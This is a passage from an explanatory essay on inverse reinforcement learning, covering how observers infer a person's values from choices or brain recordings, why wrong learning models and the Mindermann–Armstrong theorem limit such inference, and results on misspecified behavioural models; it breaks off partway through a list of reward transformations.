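# Inferring human values from behaviour and brain data when the model of how people learn is wrong

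## Inferring a person's values from what they do or what their brain does

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is the problem of working out what a person wants from a record of what they do. In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a system receives numerical rewards and searches for behaviour that earns the most reward. IRL reverses this by starting from the behaviour and looking for rewards that would explain it. Engineers use IRL to teach robots and self-driving cars from human demonstrations, and biologists have used it to study animals. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, has proposed it as a way for AI systems to learn human values.

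In an essay on the pitfalls of IRL, Jacob Steinhardt and Owain Evans describe someone who walks from her house to a café that has already closed. They point out that what a system should infer about her wants depends on what she knew. If the system assumes she knew the opening hours, it must conclude that she wanted something other than a drink, such as the walk. If it allows that she may have been mistaken, the same walk is good evidence that she wanted a drink. Even a complete record of her steps can't settle which explanation is right, because it is consistent with both.

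### States, actions and rewards

IRL usually describes the person's surroundings as a Markov decision process. The process has a set of states (the situations she can be in), a set of actions, and a transition function T(s′ | s, a), which gives the probability that action a in state s leads to state s′. For a driver, the states are positions and orientations of the car, the actions are movements of the steering wheel and pedals, and the transition function describes the physics of the car. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less than earlier ones.

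The reward function gives each situation or action a number for how much the person wants it, and formally represents her values. The policy specifies what she does, or how likely she is to do it, in each situation. The person is called the demonstrator, and the system that infers her reward function is called the observer. In the standard problem, the observer is given the states, the actions, usually the transitions, and some of the demonstrator's choices, and has to infer the reward function.

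*Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026) credits Russell with introducing inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) in 1998, and notes that control theorists had studied essentially the same problem since Kalman's work of 1964, under the name inverse optimal control. *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007) restates Russell's formulation, in which the observer has measurements of the agent's behaviour over time, measurements of the agent's sensory inputs, and a model of the environment. The observer in the café case has no measurements of sensory inputs, and would have much less to guess if they knew whether she had seen the opening hours.

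The first algorithms came in Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000). Ng and Russell assumed that the demonstrator behaves optimally and asked which reward functions are consistent with that. For a finite set of states, and a demonstrator who always takes action a₁, the answer is a set of linear inequalities, which Alexander (2018), in The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, sets out:

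(P₁ − Pₐ)(I − γP₁)⁻¹ R ≥ 0 for every other action a.

Here R lists the reward of each state, and P₁ and Pₐ are the tables of transition probabilities under a₁ and under the alternative. The product (I − γP₁)⁻¹R is the total discounted reward the demonstrator can expect from each starting state if she keeps taking a₁. The condition is therefore that, in every state, switching to another action for one step would not take her somewhere better on average.

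Many reward functions pass that test. A reward of zero everywhere passes it for any behaviour, because every action is then equally good. Ng and Russell called this degeneracy and dealt with it by adding rules of thumb, such as preferring small rewards and preferring the reward function under which the observed policy outperforms other policies by the widest margin. These rules make the answer unique and easy to compute, but they add no information about the demonstrator, whose actual values may be neither simple nor sharply separated from the alternatives.

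### The Bayesian form and Boltzmann choice

Ramachandran and Amir replaced the search for one best reward function with a probability distribution over all of them. Write R for a reward function and D for the observed choices. Bayes' theorem then gives

P(R | D) = P(D | R) × P(R) / P(D).

The prior, P(R), is what the observer believes about the person's values before seeing any data. The likelihood, P(D | R), is the probability that someone with those values would have behaved this way. The posterior, P(R | D), is the observer's revised belief, and dividing by P(D) only makes the posterior probabilities sum to one. To compute the likelihood, the observer needs a behavioural model, which is a psychological rule for how a reward function produces behaviour.

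Invented numbers for the café example show how much the rule affects the inference. Suppose the prior is 80% that the woman wants a drink and 20% that she wants a walk, and that a person who wants a walk takes this route half the time. An observer that assumes she has full knowledge might put the chance of her walking to a closed café for a drink at 5%, allowing for a mistake. The products are 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.04 for the drink and 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.10 for the walk, so the posterior probability that she wants a walk is 71%. If the observer instead assumes that she probably doesn't know the hours, it might raise the 5% to 90%. The products are then 0.72 and 0.10, so the posterior probability that she wants a drink is 88%, even though the prior and the observed behaviour are the same.

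Most work in this tradition uses one behavioural model, Boltzmann-rational choice. It needs a measure of how good each action is, counting the future. The optimal Q-value, Q*(s, a), is the total discounted reward that a person can expect if she takes action a in state s and acts optimally ever after. The probability of each action is then

P(a | s, R) = exp(β Q*(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q*(s, a′)),

where the sum runs over all the actions a′ open to her. The inverse temperature β says how reliably she picks the better option. At β = 0 she chooses at random, and as β grows she approaches someone who never errs. Large mistakes are rarer than small ones at any value in between, which is much of the model's appeal.

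Take a person who chooses option A over option B 73% of the time, in a single step with no later consequences, so that the Q-values are simply the rewards. With two options the formula reduces to

P(A) = 1 / (1 + exp(−β(R_A − R_B))),

and solving for the gap in reward gives

R_A − R_B = ln(0.73 / 0.27) / β ≈ 0.99 / β.

If a person's choices follow a softmax rule and she chooses A over B 73% of the time, the difference in value she places on them depends on the inverse temperature β, which measures how reliably she chooses the option she values more. If β is 1, she values A about 1.0 more than B. If β is 2, the gap is about 0.5. Observing a million more choices between A and B would make the percentage more precise but leave the gap as uncertain as before. The absolute values can't be inferred either, since adding ten to both rewards changes none of the probabilities. As long as β is positive,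 we can still infer that she values A more than B. That is enough to predict this one choice, but not to decide how much of something else she would give up to get A.

The evidence that Boltzmann choice describes people well is mixed. *Efficient Probabilistic Performance Bounds for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) cites several studies in which the model supported accurate learning from human demonstrations or predicted human actions well. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, cite work that found observable differences between human data and data generated from the standard assumptions, and they regard those assumptions as wrong in most applications. Both positions can be right, because a model can predict actions well and still be false. The inferred reward needs to match a person's real intentions if the goal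 is to learn what that person values, but Skalse and Abate note that an engineer who wants a robot to copy a skill has no reason to care whether it does.

### A demonstrator who is still learning

Ramachandran and Amir assumed that the demonstrator is trying to maximise her total reward, which rules out choosing an option just to find out what it is like. They also assumed that her policy stays fixed throughout the recording, which lets the observer treat each choice as separate evidence and multiply the probabilities together. Both assumptions may hold for someone choosing a café in a town where she has lived for twenty years, but neither holds for someone who moved there last week.

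Psychologists have a standard account of how the newcomer's expectations change. The delta rule, which Rescorla and Wagner published in 1972, moves an expectation towards each new outcome by a fixed fraction of the error:

new expectation = old expectation + α × (outcome − old expectation).

The difference in brackets is the prediction error, and α, between 0 and 1, is the learning rate. Suppose she expects a cup of coffee to be worth 0.5, has a learning rate of 0.2, and gets a cup worth 1. The prediction error is 0.5, so her expectation rises by a fifth of that, to 0.6. If the next cup is worth nothing, the error is −0.6 and her expectation drops to 0.48. With a learning rate of 1, her expectation of a café would always equal the value of the last cup she had there.

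The delta rule describes what a learner expects, but not how she acts on it. Wilson and Collins, in *Ten simple rules for the computational modeling of behavioral data* (2019), combine it with Boltzmann choice, using expectations in place of Q-values. The resulting model has just two adjustable numbers, the learning rate and the inverse temperature. *The relationship between anxious traits and learning about changes in stochasticity* compares six models, all of which pair the same two rules. Either rule can be replaced. *Exploration–Exploitation Mechanisms in Recurrent Neural Networks and Human Learners* builds 21 models by combining a learning rule (the delta rule or a Bayesian one) with various choice rules. Wilson and Collins also describe a model in which people tend to repeat earlier choices regardless of the outcome. To infer values from a learner's behaviour, an observer has to assume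 some such combination, or at least a list of candidates.

People use "learning" for both the demonstrator's learning algorithm and the observer's inference procedure, but the two are different. The learning algorithm is a process in the person's head, and the observer can be wrong about it. The inference procedure is the computation by which the observer gets from choices to a posterior, and its designers know exactly what it does. Ramachandran and Amir sampled from the posterior by a random walk through possible reward functions, which becomes slow when there are many states. Bajgar and colleagues made a large advance in inference with a method that fits a neural network to approximate the posterior directly and works from the raw pixels of video games. But their likelihood is the same Boltzmann formula over optimal Q-values that Ramachandran and Amir used nineteen years earlier, and a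 better approximation to the posterior does not correct a wrong likelihood.

### Wrong models and undecided ones

A small example shows what can happen when the observer leaves learning out. At two equally good cafés, every cup is worth 1 to every customer. Newcomers start with an expectation of zero for both cafés and learn by the delta rule at a rate of 0.2. After each newcomer has had five cups at café A and one at café B, their expectation is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 0.67, for A and 0.20 for B. With an inverse temperature of 2, they choose A next time with a probability of 72%.

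Suppose an observer records that next choice from a thousand such newcomers. The observer has the right choice rule and the right inverse temperature, but assumes that people already know how good each café is. It infers a reward gap of ln(0.72 / 0.28) / 2, or about 0.47, in favour of A, when the true gap is zero. It still predicts what another newcomer at the same stage will do as well as possible.

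The observer's model is misspecified, which means that it rules out the true process. No amount of similar data will fix this. With data from ten thousand newcomers, the observer would just become more certain of the 0.47 estimate.

Suppose next that the observer widens its model to allow that customers may either prefer A or still be learning about B. The model is no longer misspecified, because it now includes the true process. But both explanations predict 72%, so the observer cannot tell from the thousand choices which is right. This problem, which also arises in the 73% example, is called non-identifiability. Several reward functions fit the data equally well, and more data of the same kind cannot distinguish them. Ramachandran and Amir illustrate it with a four-state process in which a high reward at any one of three states reasonably explains the same policy.

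Non-identifiability and misspecification call for different remedies. When a model is non-identifiable, the posterior stays spread over the rival reward functions, so an observer can at least report the uncertainty, and a different kind of data may resolve it. Following the same newcomers for some months would resolve it here, because learners drift towards an even split as they get to know café B, and people who really prefer A don't. Steinhardt and Evans warn that such long records are scarce. Internet services collect short snapshots of very many people far more easily than a long history of one person, and even the long histories mostly cover what people do online. When a model is misspecified, the posterior may be narrow and wrong, and the calculation may contain no sign of the error.

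A system can predict a person's behaviour well and still be wrong about her values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on a boring task to reach an important goal on day 100. A system that assumes she enjoys boring tasks predicts her correctly on 99 of the 100 days. A system that correctly identifies her goal but makes a few small mistakes about how she pursues it can easily score lower. Designers who then choose by accuracy would pick the system that is wrong about her values. Steinhardt and Evans consider the objection that the way a person does a dull job usually shows that it serves a further goal, so a correct account should predict the finer details better. They find this reasonable but doubt that it always holds, and point to language modelling, where for years simple statistics of word sequences predicted text better than models built on grammatical structure.

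A behavioural model can also be wrong about things other than knowledge and learning. Steinhardt and Evans mention a man who keeps forgetting his passwords. An observer might infer from his key-presses that he likes resetting them. A pilot who hits back at an attacker by reflex may or may not be expressing a value at all, and an observer has to decide what counts as an action before asking what the action reveals. The next section presents an impossibility theorem that formally answers how far behaviour could ever settle such questions.

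### Why record the brain

If choices alone carry too little information, researchers can model the person in more detail or measure something besides choices, and brain recordings could help with both. Two people who choose A equally often may differ in how their brains respond to the outcome, and a signal that followed the prediction error would be direct evidence about how each of them learns. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) proposes inferring the brain's reward functions from behaviour, anatomy and neural data together, then building selected ones into AI systems while leaving out drives such as aggression. The proposal relies on the well-studied link between the brain's reward systems and reinforcement learning.

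Researchers who use brain recordings still need a behavioural model. In the usual method, described by Wilson and Collins, a researcher fits a learning model to a person's choices, uses the model to compute hidden quantities such as the value of each option at each moment, and then looks for brain activity that correlates with them. These quantities come from the assumed learning algorithm, so if the algorithm is wrong, the researcher is looking for the wrong signal and may still find brain activity that correlates with it.

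Brain data alone can also fail to determine what a brain's objectives are. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* reports that a language model trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English were equally good at predicting the brain responses of English speakers listening to podcasts, although few of those listeners could have been translating from German. It concludes that current methods of comparing artificial networks with brains cannot recover the brain's objectives. This evidence comes from work on vision and language, so it does not settle whether recordings from the brain's reward system would do better.

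### What would count as a wrong answer

When the assumed learning algorithm is wrong, how far off the inferred values are depends partly on how the error is measured. Ramachandran and Amir used two measures. Reward loss is the distance between the inferred reward function and the true one. Policy loss is how much the person would lose, by her own true rewards, if a system acted on the inferred ones. An observer that doubles every reward has a large reward loss but no policy loss, since the best course of action is the same. In the example of the two cafés, there is reward loss, but a system that sends customers to A does them no harm as long as the coffee is equally good. If B were slightly better, the same error would send people to the wrong café every day.

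Skalse and Abate argue that every behavioural model simple enough to use will be somewhat false. They ask whether a mostly accurate model yields mostly accurate values, or whether a slight error in the model can produce a large error in the inferred reward. Misspecification may be manageable in the first case, but in the second, they write, it may be "practically insurmountable". The same question arises wherever someone fits rewards to human choices, including when developers train chatbots on comparisons made by paid raters.

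## Proofs that behaviour alone does not fix a person's values

Someone who follows the café newcomers for long enough can tell which of them prefer café A and which don't yet know café B. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, asked what would still be missing if the observer had every such record. In his "easy goal inference problem", the observer has unlimited computing power and the person's complete policy, a lookup table of what she would do after any sequence of observations. The task is to find any reasonable approximation to what she wants.

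Such a table goes far beyond any real data set. It lists what she would order in cafés she will never visit, and how she would answer any question about her tastes. Each entry depends on everything she has seen so far, so the table also covers how she learns. For example, it gives her order after five good cups and after five bad ones. An observer who has the table can already predict her choices as well as possible. Even then, Christiano considers the problem wide open, and he thinks it would stay very hard for a human making simple decisions in a toy universe.

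### Why a perfect predictor only imitates

A system that perfectly predicts a mediocre chess player can play mediocre chess. To play better on her behalf, it must treat winning as her goal and giving away her queen as a blunder. The record of her moves does not mark which ones were blunders, and a perfect predictor reproduces the good and bad moves alike. The rules of chess specify the goal, but no such rules specify what a person wants from her career or her city.

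Christiano concludes that the model of a person's mistakes is "the main affair", because it determines which parts of her behaviour a system should keep or discard. Predictive accuracy can't show which model is right, since two models can predict the same actions but classify different ones as mistakes. The error models in use are mostly very simple, such as random noise in the observations or Boltzmann choice. Christiano accepts that these are good enough in narrow domains like driving from one place to another, where people behave roughly rationally, but doubts they are adequate for designing a city or running a company.

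He also doubts that a clean line exists. Human decisions come from a messy set of interacting processes that evolution shaped for reproduction, so the most principled answer to what the brain is optimising may be "reproductive success", which is not the kind of answer people are looking for. Cognitive scientists might one day solve the problem, but he thinks they are more likely to find that the question was never well defined.

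### Any reward function fits any behaviour

Christiano's case rests on judgement about how messy people are. Mindermann and Armstrong supplied a proof in their 2018 paper *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They assume the observer knows the environment and the person's policy π perfectly. They call the behavioural model a "planner", which is a function p that takes a reward function R and returns a policy. The planner contains all of the person's rationality and biases. Each candidate reward function gives every action in every state a number between −1 and 1. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the person if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those values and that way of pursuing them would do exactly what she does.

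The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function R, some planner p satisfies p(R) = π. To prove it for any π and R, define p as the function that returns π for every reward function. Then p(R) = π.

That planner describes someone whose values make no difference to what she does. Requiring planners to respond to rewards would exclude it but wouldn't solve the problem. A planner p could return π for the reward function R and the optimal policy for every other reward function. It would respond to rewards almost everywhere and still make R compatible with π.

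The same difficulty appears in the Bayesian calculation. To get the likelihood of a policy given a reward function, the observer has to sum over planners:

P(π | R) = Σ P(π | R, p) P(p).

As Mindermann and Armstrong point out, the likelihood of a policy given a reward function cannot be calculated until the observer supplies P(p), a prior over planners. Suppose a café customer can order tea or coffee, once in the morning and once in the evening, which gives her four possible policies. Suppose also that the observer has a finite list of candidate reward functions and considers every planner equally likely. Exactly a quarter of the planners turn any given reward function into any given policy, so the likelihood of what she does is 1/4 whatever she wants. The posterior is therefore the same as the prior, and the observer learns nothing about her values from her orders.

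Suppose she orders coffee in the morning and tea in the evening. Five accounts of her choices follow. Mindermann and Armstrong construct the first three for any policy and call them degenerate. The fourth is an explanation a friend might give, in which she prefers coffee at any hour but goes along with the evening waiter, who always suggests tea.

| Account | Reward function | Planner | What a helper maximising that reward would serve |
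|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Returns her actual orders, whatever the rewards | Anything |
| Greedy | 1 for the drink she actually orders, 0 for the other | Picks the highest immediate reward | Coffee in the morning, tea in the evening |
| Anti-greedy | −1 for the drink she actually orders, 0 for the other | Picks the lowest immediate reward | Tea in the morning, coffee in the evening |
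| Waiter | Coffee 0.5, tea 0.2 | Picks the highest reward in the morning, takes the waiter's suggestion in the evening | Coffee both times |
| Waiter, with signs flipped | Coffee −0.5, tea −0.2 | Picks the lowest reward in the morning, takes the waiter's suggestion in the evening | Tea both times |

All five accounts predict every order correctly. On the indifferent account, she wants nothing and follows a routine. On the greedy account, she wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake, so a helper can only copy her. On the anti-greedy account, she always does what she least wants. The last account comes from a general construction. For any planner p, define −p as the planner that reverses the sign of the rewards before applying p, so that −p(R) = p(−R). If p(R) = π, where π is her behaviour, then −p(−R) = π as well. So for any account that fits her behaviour, another fits equally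 well and attributes the opposite values to her.

Researchers knew before 2018 that behaviour does not fully determine rewards, but the earlier problems were milder. Shifting or rescaling all the rewards does not change how policies rank, and other ambiguities disappear if the observer can watch an optimal person in enough different environments. Neither fact helps an observer choose among the five accounts, because each account can be extended to any further environment in which someone watches her. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) cites the 2018 paper for the claim that observers can't in general robustly identify rewards from demonstrations, and treats this as a reason to prefer interactive feedback. But Christiano's lookup table includes her answers to questions, so the theorem covers what she would tell a researcher as well as what she would order.

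How much harm could a helper do by acting on the wrong account? The usual measure is regret, another name for policy loss. Write V*_R for the best total reward that any policy can achieve under R, and V^π_R for what policy π achieves, where π is now the policy of the helper. Then

Reg(π, R) = V*_R − V^π_R.

Mindermann and Armstrong take over a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for systems that receive corrupted rewards. Whatever policy the helper follows,

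max over R of Reg(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Reg(π′, R).

In words, under some reward function the helper's policy is at least half as bad as the worst policy it could have chosen. The helper's regret under R plus its regret under the sign-flipped twin, −R, equals V*_R + V*_−R, because the terms for π cancel. This sum is the distance between the best and the worst policy under R, so at least one of the two regrets is at least half that distance. Choosing the R for which the distance is greatest gives the bound. For example, if a customer values one of tea and coffee at 1 and the other at −1, a helper that tosses a coin to choose between them has an expected regret of 1 out of a possible 2, which is exactly half.

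This is a worst case over every mathematically possible reward function, including many implausible ones. An observer with a sensible prior over planners would do much better on average. The theorem shows only that the observer can't learn this prior from the person's behaviour.

### Why simplicity does not choose the right account

Similar theorems apply in other fields without stopping research there. Any finite set of measurements, for example, is compatible with infinitely many physical laws, and physicists prefer the simple ones. An observer might likewise choose the simplest pair that fits the behaviour.

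Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of the object. Suppose the shortest program that outputs a compatible pair is a million bits long. Running that pair's planner on its reward function produces her policy. A few more instructions can turn the policy into the indifferent planner and attach a reward of zero. They can instead turn it into the reward function that gives 1 for doing what she does and attach the greedy planner, which is little more than a loop that looks for the largest number. If the extra instructions take 200 bits, all three degenerate pairs have programs of at most 1,000,200 bits. The degenerate pairs are therefore always close to the minimum, however complicated the person is.

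The proof requires a reasonable choice of programming language, because the length of a program depends on the language. Someone could design a language in which the waiter account is the single symbol 0 and every rival runs to millions of bits. For any two languages, the lengths differ by at most a constant, but that constant can be arbitrarily large. Mindermann and Armstrong therefore call a language c-reasonable if the operations that build the degenerate pairs and flip the signs never add more than c bits, and they leave it to intuition how small c should be. Ordinary programming languages would easily meet this definition, but how to define a reasonable language in general is an old open problem.

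The three degenerate pairs are near the minimum length but may not be at it. Under the usual simplicity prior, each extra bit halves the probability, so a pair that is 200 bits longer than its rival starts out 2²⁰⁰ times less probable. If the pair we would call reasonable were the shortest, simplicity could still select it over the degenerate three. The paper's claim that Occam's razor fails against those three therefore also requires the reasonable pair to be well above the minimum. Mindermann and Armstrong label this a conjecture and describe their arguments for it as mostly qualitative.

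Mindermann and Armstrong mainly argue that a reasonable account contains a great deal of information about bias. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A reasonable planner would have to get the size of that effect right for every product and every person. The degenerate pairs don't need this information, because under the greedy account nothing she does is a bias. People also disagree about what counts as irrational. In a 1984 study, Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In a 1974 study of choices between gambles, participants disagreed about which choice was rational, and some changed their minds after hearing an argument. An account of her values therefore seems to contain choices made by whoever wrote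 it, which can't be inferred from her policy. Mindermann and Armstrong also note that philosophers and economists have looked for a simple way to infer values from behaviour for a very long time without finding one.

Critics have replied that these arguments show only that the reasonable account is complicated, not that it is more complicated than her behaviour. Her behaviour is complicated too, and the shortest way to generate it may be to simulate someone with those values and biases. Every degenerate pair would then contain the reasonable account and be slightly longer. The critics add that a physicist could build degenerate theories in the same way, by putting the whole history of the universe into the initial conditions and leaving the laws empty, and nobody gives up on simplicity in physics for that reason. The comparison is weaker than it looks, because a physicist who only wants predictions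 doesn't need to separate the laws from the initial conditions, while a helper has to separate the planner from the values so that it can maximise the values and discard the planner. But the critics are right that the arguments don't show the reasonable account is more complicated than her behaviour, so the conjecture remains unproven.

In a c-reasonable language, the sign-flipped twin's length differs from the original's by at most c bits, whether the original is simple or complicated. Flipping the signs twice gives back the original, so neither version is inherently shorter. A language with a built-in command for finding the largest number might make one version a few bits shorter, and a language with a command for finding the smallest might do the same for the other. If an observer relied on simplicity alone, the choice of programming language would determine whether they inferred a person's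 values or the exact opposite.

The obvious repairs do not go far either. A penalty on complicated reward functions favours the indifferent pair, whose reward is zero, while a penalty on complicated planners favours the greedy one. Counting running time as well as length seems to rule out the greedy pair, since the greedy planner has to consult her policy once for every possible action. But Mindermann and Armstrong sketch a proof in an appendix that this does not rule out the greedy pair if planners may read the code of a reward function. An engineer could ban the three pairs by name, but the next candidate might then be the greedy account with one Tuesday evening marked as a slip, and there is one such variant for every evening.

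They think an observer needs a normative assumption, which is a premise about what counts as a value or a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply it. One example is "She mostly does what she wants", which rules out the anti-greedy account but doesn't decide between the greedy account and the waiter account. They expect that a few assumptions of this sort might let an observer infer the rest from data. For instance, Rohin Shah and colleagues start from a planner close to Boltzmann choice in their attempt to learn the planner.

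### Whether brain data escape the theorem

The theorem concerns a policy, which is a map from inputs to outputs. A brain is a particular mechanism, and many mechanisms can produce the same map. Someone who could see the mechanism might be able to rule out most of the accounts that fit the behaviour.

An example in Mindermann and Armstrong's own appendix supports this reply. Alice is playing poker against Bob and has to call or fold. She may want to win his money, or she may be attracted to him and hope to flatter him by letting him win. In this hand the two reward functions are exact opposites, yet her decision to call is consistent with both. If she wants the money, she has worked out from the cards that Bob probably has the weaker hand. If she wants to flatter him, she has inferred from his confident manner that he has the stronger one. If Alice were a program, we could tell which reward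 function she had by reading her code. One version estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half, while the other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half.

Brain recordings could help in a similar way in the café example. If the customer is indifferent, her brain might contain a fixed list of orders. A signal that changed after each cup and then altered her next order would rule out such a list. Such a signal could also distinguish a newcomer from a regular who dislikes café B. Internal evidence is therefore strongest when the observer is comparing two specific mechanisms that differ inside the brain.

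As the appendix also points out, we know what Alice wants in the poker example because the programmer called one variable the cards and another the probability of winning. If the names were random strings, the reader would have to work out what each quantity represents. Neurons have no such names, but researchers can often find out what a signal responds to by changing the cards or the coffee and seeing what happens. They still dispute what the best-known value signals measure. Even knowing what a signal responds to doesn't settle which quantities count as what Alice wants.

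Suppose a perfect recording confirms the waiter account in every detail. One signal is stronger for coffee than for tea, and another, which responds to the waiter's suggestion, outweighs the first in the evening. The researchers know both signals exactly and can predict what would happen if they suppressed either. The same recording still fits two interpretations. They may call the first signal her value and the second a weakness for suggestion, in which case a good helper brings her coffee. Or they may say that she values getting on with the waiter, so both signals are values and the tea is no mistake. A premise such as "social pressure distorts what people want" would settle which is right, but it is a claim about what should count as a value, and the researchers cannot get it from the circuit diagram.

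Whether a brain signal represents value or dislike also depends on how researchers label it. If a person chooses the drink that produces the higher firing rate, researchers can say that the firing rate represents value and the person maximises it, or just as well that it represents dislike and the person chooses what they dislike more. Researchers rightly use the first description, but it relies on the assumption that people tend to pursue what they value.

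Steven Byrnes, another AI safety researcher, asked Armstrong in an online discussion whether a perfect model of the human brain would help. Byrnes guessed that it would not, unless there were also a function that takes a snapshot of the brain model and returns the associated beliefs, preferences and biases. That seems right, because brain data can narrow the list of mechanisms to one, but someone would still have to write the function.

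### Proposals that add the missing assumptions

One proposal is to infer an agent's goal from its program by scoring how intelligent the agent is relative to each possible goal and looking for goals with high scores. This would rule out the sign-flipped account, since a person who is fairly good at getting what she wants is bad at getting the opposite. The greedy account is harder to rule out because she is perfect at doing whatever she does. The indifferent account also scores perfectly, since everyone succeeds at a goal that anything would satisfy. The score must therefore penalise elaborate goals and give little credit for easy ones, and its designer has to choose the size of each adjustment. The procedure also looks for a single goal, but a person made up of competing processes may not pursue any goal efficiently, much like a committee whose members have never reached a sensible compromise.

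Armstrong's own research agenda makes its assumptions explicit. According to *Some comments on Stuart Armstrong's Research Agenda v0.9*, it starts from "partial preferences", simple judgements that A is better than B, each tied to the mental model the person was using when she showed or stated it. The observer sorts these by level, with preferences about preferences higher up, and combines them from the top down into a single utility function over possible histories of the world. In the café, a wish to be less easily led by waiters would sit above a preference for tea or coffee, and could count against the evening tea. Deciding what qualifies as a partial preference and why the higher levels go first requires normative judgement.

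Knowing some of a person's values may also help to infer others. De Font-Reaulx (2025), in *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, accepts that many values can produce the same behaviour, but he is mainly concerned with things people care about and never get to act on. He is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, would not want a scorpion in the bedroom, because a scorpion threatens other things that people value, such as health. In his formula, an outcome's value is its intrinsic value plus the difference it makes to other valued outcomes. If flu is worth −10 to a woman, and she believes that a vaccine cuts her risk from 30% to 10%, then being vaccinated is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2 to her, even if she doesn't value vaccination in itself.

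This gives an observer much more information than separate numbers for separate outcomes, and it rules out the greedy account, in which every action is its own reward. It also shows how one secure judgement about a person's values could support others, but somebody has to supply that first judgement. If flu were worth +10 to her, the same formula would make vaccination worth −2, and she would still go to the same clinic if her planner always picked the worse option. de Font-Reaulx deals with ambiguous behaviour by using prior information about people's values and beliefs. In his example, Ben takes a tin of anchovies off the shelf, and an observer who already knows that Ben hates anchovies concludes that he meant to buy tuna. People do interpret behaviour this way, but the inference depends on already knowing one of the person's values.

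### How people manage to read one another

People often agree about what others want, which Mindermann and Armstrong consider consistent with their theorem. The theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so if people reach similar conclusions, they must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. These assumptions needn't be conscious. People may share a way of describing minds in which "she likes coffee but gives in to the waiter" is a short description, even though the full program for it would be enormous. This also fits Mindermann and Armstrong's evidence that people disagree about rationality, provided that the shared assumptions are coarse and the disagreements are about details.

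A 2017 experiment shows such inference succeeding. In *Neural computations underlying inverse reinforcement learning in the human brain*, Collette, Pauli and colleagues analysed data from 43 people who watched others play slot machines while functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) measured their brain activity by tracking changes in blood oxygen. Each participant had first ranked ten foods. They then watched two agents choose between pairs of foods, one with tastes like their own and one with very different tastes. Afterwards, every participant could correctly rank the foods by each agent's preferences.

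In the main task, three slot machines gave out the same three foods with different, fixed probabilities. On 100 trials the participant saw an agent choose between two machines but never saw which food came out. On another 50 trials the participant chose, knowing they would be asked to eat one of the foods they won. The agents were simulations that learned the value of each machine from prediction errors and chose by the Boltzmann rule, but the participants thought they were watching real people on live video.

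A participant who copied the agent with different tastes would end up with food they disliked. Participants found their own best machine about equally often whichever agent they had watched, although they chose the worst machine more often after watching the dissimilar agent. Collette and colleagues compared several models of how participants did this. The best was a form of IRL in which the participant uses the agent's known tastes to work out what the machines contain, then applies their own tastes. It outperformed a model that learned only how the agent ranked the machines, and also an imitation model, even when that model could reverse its preferences for a dissimilar agent.

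In the scans, activity in the dorsomedial prefrontal cortex, a region at the front of the brain that is active when people think about other minds, rose with the chosen machine's value to the agent, whichever agent the participant watched. The researchers found no region that tracked the machine's value by the participant's own tastes during watching. Participants with a stronger signal for the dissimilar agent tended to choose better for themselves (correlation 0.39).

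This is good evidence that people can reason from someone else's values without adopting them. It is weaker evidence that they share assumptions about values, because participants in the main task already knew what the agent liked and had to infer the machines' contents, whereas IRL usually starts with the environment and infers what the person likes. Participants had learned the agents' tastes in the earlier stage with the pairs of foods. Everyone got the right answer there, apparently by assuming that an agent picks the food it prefers, which is a normative assumption. But they had just reported their own tastes in the same way, so the set-up made it almost explicit that the choices showed preferences.

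In its full form, the winning model assumes that the observer and the agent start with the same beliefs about the machines, and that the observer knows this. It also treats the agent as a Bayesian learner, which the simulated agents were not. The full calculation was intractable, so Collette and colleagues fitted a shortcut with adjustable updating constants. They note that these constants can also capture differences in how much each participant likes the middle-ranked food, and that this helps explain why the model predicts choices of the middle machine so much better than imitation does. Some of the model's advantage may therefore come from describing the participants' own tastes more flexibly.

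None of the agents was suggestible or had any other systematic bias. They departed from the best choice only because of incomplete learning and random variation, so participants never had to decide whether a repeated choice was a preference or a mistake. Researchers could test the claim about shared assumptions directly by using agents who regularly act against their own tastes and checking whether observers from different backgrounds identify the same choices as errors.

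## How large an error a slightly wrong model can cause

Mindermann and Armstrong's theorem concerns an observer who starts with no model of behaviour. In practice, researchers adopt a model such as Boltzmann choice, accept that it is slightly wrong, and hope that the inferred values will be only slightly wrong too. Skalse and Abate proved in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) and later papers that a tiny error in some parts of the model can make the inferred values badly wrong. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan proved in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) that under certain conditions a small error in the model causes only a small error in the values. The results are compatible because they rest on different assumptions about how much the observer already knows.

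### Which reward functions count as the same

Skalse and Abate write f for the observer's behavioural model and g for the process that really produces the behaviour. Both turn a reward function into a policy, like Mindermann and Armstrong's planners. If the person's true reward function is R\*, the observer sees the policy g(R\*) and looks for a reward function R_h that would produce the same policy under its own model:

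f(R_h) = g(R\*).

The model is misspecified whenever f differs from g, as in the two-café example, where f leaves out learning. The observer sees the whole policy, so none of the error in R_h comes from too little data. The discount factor and the transition function are parts of f, because the same rewards produce different behaviour in someone who is more patient or lives somewhere else.

Skalse and Abate use two standards for whether R_h is close enough to R\*. The weaker one requires both to have the same optimal policies. The stricter one requires both to rank all policies in the same order, which matters if a system can't find the best policy and has to choose among mediocre ones. They proved that two reward functions rank all policies identically exactly when some combination of three changes turns one into the other:

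- Positive scaling multiplies every reward by the same positive number.
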